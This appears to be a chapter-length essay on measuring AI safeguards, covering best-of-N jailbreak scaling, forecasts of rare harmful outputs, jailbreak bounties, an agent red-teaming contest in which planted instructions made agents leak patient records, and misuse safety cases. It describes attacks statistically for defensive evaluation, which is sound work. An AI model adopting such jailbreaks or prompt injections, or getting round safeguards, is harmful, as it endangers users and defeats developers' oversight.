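*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a reply from CLEVER's inventors, says that the score is for designers who can see inside their own network. A designer who knows about the staircase can calculate the slope as if it were a ramp, as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat such defences. The paper tests this on 100 ImageNet pictures, using a large network with and without two kinds of rounding. For a randomly chosen wrong label, the average score was 0.36 without rounding and 0.26 or 0.28 with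 it, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

This deals with the staircase only if designers know their network has one. Goodfellow had noted that someone aware of the problem might get reasonable estimates, but that CLEVER's output doesn't show when something unnoticed has flattened the slope. Smoothing avoids this difficulty because its theorem relies only on an average over the noise, which a random sample can bound. CLEVER's theorem depends on the maximum slope, and without further assumptions no finite sample can rule out a steeper place between the sampled points.

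### From a hundred tries to a thousand

Sampling can also answer the narrower question of how much the same attack would achieve with more tries. If each independent try against one target succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the target's chance of surviving shrinks by the same factor with every try. But when researchers averaged over many targets, such as a list of harmful requests to a language model, they found the share left unbroken often fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of *k*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Easy targets fall early, so the remaining share depends more and more on a few very hard ones.

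If the targets' values of *p* follow a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for probabilities) with parameters *a* and *b*, an exact calculation is possible.

1. The density of *p* is p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1.
2. A target with a given *p* survives *k* tries with probability (1 − p)^k. Multiplying by this changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1.
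3. Adding up over all values of *p* gives the share of targets still unbroken, B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).
4. For large *k*, this is close to C × k^(−a), where C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

When *a* is smaller, more targets have a *p* close to zero, so the unbroken share falls more slowly. In both columns of the table, first tries succeed 9% of the time on average. The varied targets have *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4.

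| Tries per target | Unbroken if all targets are equally hard | Unbroken if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 39% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 26% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 4% |

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the density of *p* near zero itself follows a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception in their data. Repeated attacks broke through on all 159 harmful requests within the budget, so no group of very hard targets slowed the decline, and the share of requests still unbroken fell faster than any power law.

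Under the same model, if a target has survived *k* tries, the chance that the next try succeeds is a/(a + b + k). When *a* and *b* are both 1, this is Laplace's 1/(k + 2). Testers with results from many similar targets can estimate how the break rates are spread, which Laplace had to assume.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this model for forecasting in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They estimated *a* from *n* tries at each of 159 harmful requests, then predicted the share unbroken after *N* tries:

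unbroken after N = unbroken after n × (n/N)^a

If 40% of requests survive 100 tries and *a* is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000. Feng and colleagues checked such forecasts on twelve combinations of attack, model and automated judge. Their predictions of the success rate after 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6 at most. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, was off by 12 points. It treats any request that survived 100 tries as unbreakable.

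An older method draws a straight line through the early results on logarithmic axes and extends it to predict success rates at larger *k*. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that these predictions are often badly wrong and sometimes exceed 100%. The points all come from the same tries, so they are not independent, and the power law the line assumes may not appear until *k* is much larger. Kazdan and colleagues got better forecasts by fitting a Beta distribution, and they spent more of their tries on the hardest targets, which matter most when *k* is large.

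### Forecasting the worst request

A deployed language model faces billions of different requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller test to estimate how bad the worst of these would be. They measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to each test request, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose with the number of requests. A test that produces no harmful answers can still help, because some requests come closer to causing harm than others.

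Researchers have found that the logarithm of the highest probability of harm among a set of requests tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −4 to −3, three quarters of its former size. If the pattern continues, the logarithm will be −2.25 for 10,000 requests and −1.69 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 should produce harm about 2% of the time.

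Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. Across all settings, 72% of their forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% were too low. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

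Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. The method assumes that the pattern seen in the test continues unchanged beyond it, and that the test includes the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while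 ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred.

No forecaster can accurately predict failures on rare prompts if the common prompts carry little information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves to fail more predictably, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

A language model's answers vary even when the request stays the same, so a small sample can miss a rare failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, an automated judge called at least one answer harmful for 74% of the requests. Judge errors could explain some of that rise. If the judge wrongly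 flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests that got only harmless answers would still have at least one flagged.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

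Rewording a request could change its estimated probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in a million to 19% on the model Phi-4. Angell and colleagues could still use the results for 30% of the requests to predict the worst case among the rest. But they had split 25 rewordings of each request at random between the two groups, so most of the unseen requests were new wordings of ones they had already measured.

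All these forecasts concern more attempts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks that build on earlier replies. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, attackers never won without a record of their earlier attempts. A forecaster who had only the results from attackers without that record would have had no successes to extrapolate from and no warning of what attackers with it achieved.

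A forecast based on one attack can fail for another, even if the attacker learns nothing between tries. From 100 tries per request with one automated attack on GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues predicted that 1,000 tries would break 74% of the requests, and the actual figure was 75%. A developer could have correctly concluded that a quarter of the requests would survive 1,000 tries of that attack, but another attack in the same study broke 99.97% of the requests with the same number of tries and the same judge.

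## What have large red-teaming exercises on AI safeguards established?

One automated attack can fail where another succeeds, so AI developers also pay people to attack their models using any method they like. This is called *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before anyone else does. These exercises test *safeguards*, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon. The largest exercises have involved thousands of hours of work or more than a million attempts.

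### A private bounty and a public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built around its Claude models. One classifier screens each request, another screens the answer as the model generates it, and either can stop the exchange.

The researchers cared most about *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a method that works on all of them is far more useful than a single answer. A report counted as a full success only if its answers to all ten test questions had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

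None of the 113 reports managed this, though nine contained answers to more than six questions. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five. Soon afterwards Anthropic invited the public to try, and its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results.

| | Private bounty | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339, the number who passed the first question |
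| Time | about 4,720 hours over two months | about 3,700 hours over a week |
| Record of attempts | 113 reports | more than 300,000 chats |
| Questions | 10 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8 on chemical weapons |
| Prizes | up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 paid in total | $10,000 and $20,000, announced on the third day; $55,000 paid in total |
| Outcome | nobody answered all ten | four people passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |

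Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the public challenge. Two months of private attacks without a universal jailbreak had not made one unlikely in a week of public attacks, so the two results are consistent. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour, finding none in 4,720 hours puts that rate below about one per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. At that limit, the public challenge would be expected to produce two or three. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 44% chance of at least one in another 3,700 hours. Counting people instead of hours, Laplace's rule gives a 65% chance that at least one of 339 newcomers would succeed after 183 people had failed.

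Those calculations assume that nothing changed between the two exercises, but several things did. The private bounty tested a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and a safeguard that refuses so much can block attacks more easily. The public challenge probably used a later version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Participants in the public challenge also had two advantages that real attackers would lack. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic made no repairs to the safeguard during the week.

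The private bounty supported a claim about the next attacker, provided that attacker resembled the participants and faced the same prototype. It was much weaker evidence that breaking in takes thousands of hours, because the 4,720 hours averaged about 26 per active participant, and one person working that long might have got much further. The payouts averaged about $20 per hour, which is low for a scarce skill, although a participant who expected to win $15,000 might have tried harder than that average suggests.

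The result also depended on what counted as the system. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had triggered. They didn't count it because the classifier had worked. Leaving it out was right for the claim that nobody fooled the classifiers, but it would have been wrong to say that nobody got past the safeguards.

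### What the successor's clean record adds

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the system in further bounties, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The paper called an attack *high-risk* if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and *universal* if it got answers to all eight.

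| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| A cheap check, then a costlier one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version, using the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

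The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed a small fraction of the computing power, so it was clearly more practical. Cunningham and colleagues also call it the most robust of the four. It may be, but one successful attack is very weak evidence. If it had been just as easy to break as the last generation, 198,000 independent attempts would have produced at most one high-risk attack about 12% of the time and no universal jailbreak 32% of the time.

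The third row gives a stronger reason for caution. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on that version without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The version is therefore an accidental positive control, because it was breakable and the bounty missed it. No one has reported a universal jailbreak that a similar bounty on the production version missed, but that bounty made only about a third as many attempts.

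Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, which puts the rate of universal jailbreaks below one per 580 hours. This is a weaker limit than the 2025 prototype's. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, which the researchers note was the longest minimum time for any version. But the shortest of thirteen search times tends to be lower than a single search time, even if the systems are equally strong.

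The comparison between versions has other weaknesses. The versions guarded different Claude models, and before the last two tests the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards. They also gave the testers sample questions with grading guides, which should have made those tests more demanding for the safeguards. Still, the later exercises establish that the last-generation design had universal jailbreaks. The people who found them needed about 27 hours on average, almost exactly as long as the typical participant in the first bounty had worked before stopping.

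### A contest in which every model fell

A month after Anthropic's public challenge, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in four weeks, for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping or handling medical records. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke a stated rule of its job, for instance by disclosing another patient's records. Automated judges evaluated the attempts first, and human experts reviewed appeals.

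More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants repeatedly broke every model and caused every type of violation. Over 96% of attempts still failed, so an owner who saw only the failure rate might have felt fairly safe.

The published success rate of 12.7% is measured per session, and a session can include several attempts, so it is higher than the roughly 3.4% found by dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts. Attackers who spoke to the agent directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and those who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. OpenAI's o3 entered late and may have looked weaker than it was because its attackers had already practised for weeks.

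The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one query per task, the attacks worked on 20% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. With ten queries, they worked on nearly all the tasks for most models, and with 100, for almost every model. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

The organisers had chosen attacks that already worked somewhere, so these figures show how often attacks succeed once people share them. Someone starting from nothing would do worse at first. But few attackers have to start from nothing, and a developer who measures only how long it takes to invent an attack will overestimate the effort needed to reuse it.

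### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, so it can report how long a break took rather than how long attackers went without one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the earlier model to answer forbidden questions about biology. The later model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

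This looks like real progress. If the two models had been equally hard to break, and the chance of success in each hour of searching had stayed constant, the second search would have lasted at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. The expert also had to invent a method to break the later model, after using an already published weakness on the earlier one.

The UK AI Security Institute stresses that progress was uneven and that some recent models could still be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, so the 40-fold increase in difficulty does not apply to AI models in general. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, contrasts five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about 15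 times easier to break than closed ones. In the institute's data, a model's general ability had almost no relation to its robustness, and developers' effort on safeguards seemed to matter much more.

The time it takes to break a system is more informative than the number of failed attempts, but it depends on who is trying. The seven hours an expert spent is only an upper limit on the expert time needed to break that system. A novice would probably have needed far longer, as the institute expects, unless the expert published the method.

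### What system cards count

Developers describe their own tests in *system cards*, documents they publish with new models. The most useful ones report how success grows with the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave these rates for prompt injection:

| Setting | After 1 attempt | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, without extra safeguards | 0% | 0% |
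| Operating a computer's screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer's screen, with safeguards | not given here | 57.1% |

A system card that reported only the single-attempt result would have badly understated the risk in computer use. Some tasks also appear to have been much harder to attack than others. About 21% of tasks survived 200 attempts, but fewer than 1% would have survived even 24 if each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success on every task. Under the Beta model that Schaeffer and colleagues used, about 11% would still survive 2,000 attempts.

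The zero for coding is good evidence of security against the attack tested. If it came from 200 independent attempts, the zero-failure bound would be 1.5% per attempt. The result doesn't cover a different attack, and it doesn't carry over to the same model in another setting, as the next row of the table shows.

A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Digital Applied (2026) highlighted a 0.41% success rate in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one Anthropic model. The rate was for adaptive prompt injection against coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, and the earlier Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09%. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, an attacker has almost no chance. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would get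 in 56% of the time. Under either reading, the newer model did better than the older one on the same test, which is the conclusion the figures best support.

Many results in the cards are comparisons of this kind. In the same card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. A buyer can learn from these comparisons whether a model is better than its predecessor, but not how much work it would take to break it.

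OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, also from September, refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI adds separate classifiers, so 8.5% is not the success rate against the whole system. OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks. Replaying old jailbreaks checks that known holes stay closed, but it is weak evidence about new attacks because it is a static test, and many academic defences passed such tests before they were broken.

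### Was Claude Fable 5 broken?

Fable 5 shows how much the verdict on a safeguard depends on what counts as a successful attack. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the problem. 0DIN, a company that sells information about jailbreaks, said that eleven methods already in its catalogue had worked on the model within hours of release.

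In the same month, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. A panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Static disguises almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models were "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

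In July, the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what a reliable jailbreak would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak for either costing less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak, and the costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

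These results can all be true. Franco counted individual harmful requests, and a model can answer some of them without being vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. The government was concerned with one jailbreak in one field, and Anthropic had addressed that jailbreak before FAR.AI published its results. FAR.AI looked for a method that would work reliably, and it stopped looking at a certain cost.

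FAR.AI's design is the most informative of these because the two weaker models served as positive controls. But those two were easy to break, and a model that resists the same attacks may still have a different weakness that costs less than $14,000 to exploit.

### From testers' hours to attackers' delays

None of these numbers measures how much harm a safeguard prevents. Seven hours of work might deter a casual attacker but would hardly slow someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. A developer can connect such numbers to harm in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes cases based on a model's inability to do harm from cases based on controls that prevent its misuse. Red-teaming matters most for cases based on controls.

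Sharma and colleagues made a rough calculation of this kind. They assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long project. If the project needed ten detailed answers, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This figure is correct only if the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak would undermine that assumption because the same method works on one step after another.

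Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a fuller version for a hypothetical developer worried about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get them answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of answers obtained against the hours spent getting past the safeguards.
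3. The developer adds time for obstacles that are awkward to include in the main test. For example, testers keep their accounts when they would have lost them, and a separate team estimates how long replacing a banned account takes.
4. An *uplift model* converts the extra hours into expected harm, and the developer compares the result with a limit set in advance.
5. Testing continues after release. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

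In the fourth step, let *a* be the expected number of attempts to cause harm each year, *D* the average damage if one succeeds, *f(t)* the density of the time people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the harm that the model adds. Safeguards enter through *p*. If a novice can use *Q* answers a day, *r* answers take *r/Q* days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for those answers takes a further *E(r)* days, then

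p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and the novice can use five a day, so it takes 20 days, and the safeguards add another 40. Perhaps half of such novices would persist for 20 days and a tenth for 60. The delay would then make four fifths of those who would have finished give up.

Suppose instead that the novice finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours. It works for all 100 questions, so the project takes about 21 days instead of 20, even though the time to the first break has increased 40-fold. But if the developer repairs every break within a day, and each new one takes seven hours to find, the novice needs 140 hours of searching to get through 20 days of questions. That adds more than 17 eight-hour days and nearly doubles the length of the project. In this example, most of the protection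 comes from the speed of repair, which an ordinary red-teaming exercise doesn't measure. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest testing it separately, by giving variations of a known jailbreak to several testers and measuring how long each one lasts.

They describe their uplift model as a toy model with very uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made conservative. Three assumptions seem to me the hardest to secure.

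The safety case needs testers who are, on average, more competent than individual novices, with at least the same resources and good reason to try. Hiring experts and paying them for success may achieve that. But an enormous number of people can attack a public model, and the first break will come from the best or luckiest of them rather than the average one. FAR.AI's $14,000 is also less than half of what a novice in this safety case might be able to spend.

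The uplift model also treats attempts as independent, although one published jailbreak can help all attackers at once. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by letting testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as attackers might. They also simulate a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available to everyone. With their example parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, long enough for a response within one month. A method that circulates privately is more dangerous because testers may never find it, leaving the estimate unchanged.

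Finally, the developer has to notice a break and repair it promptly. In the hypothetical case, the developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours. With Fable 5, 19 days passed between the government's restrictions and the model's return to users on 1 July. That would fit within the one-month limit, and the jailbreak was of no use while access was cut off. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. Even for a closed model, a month is too long if an attacker needs only a few answers and can act on them in days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.
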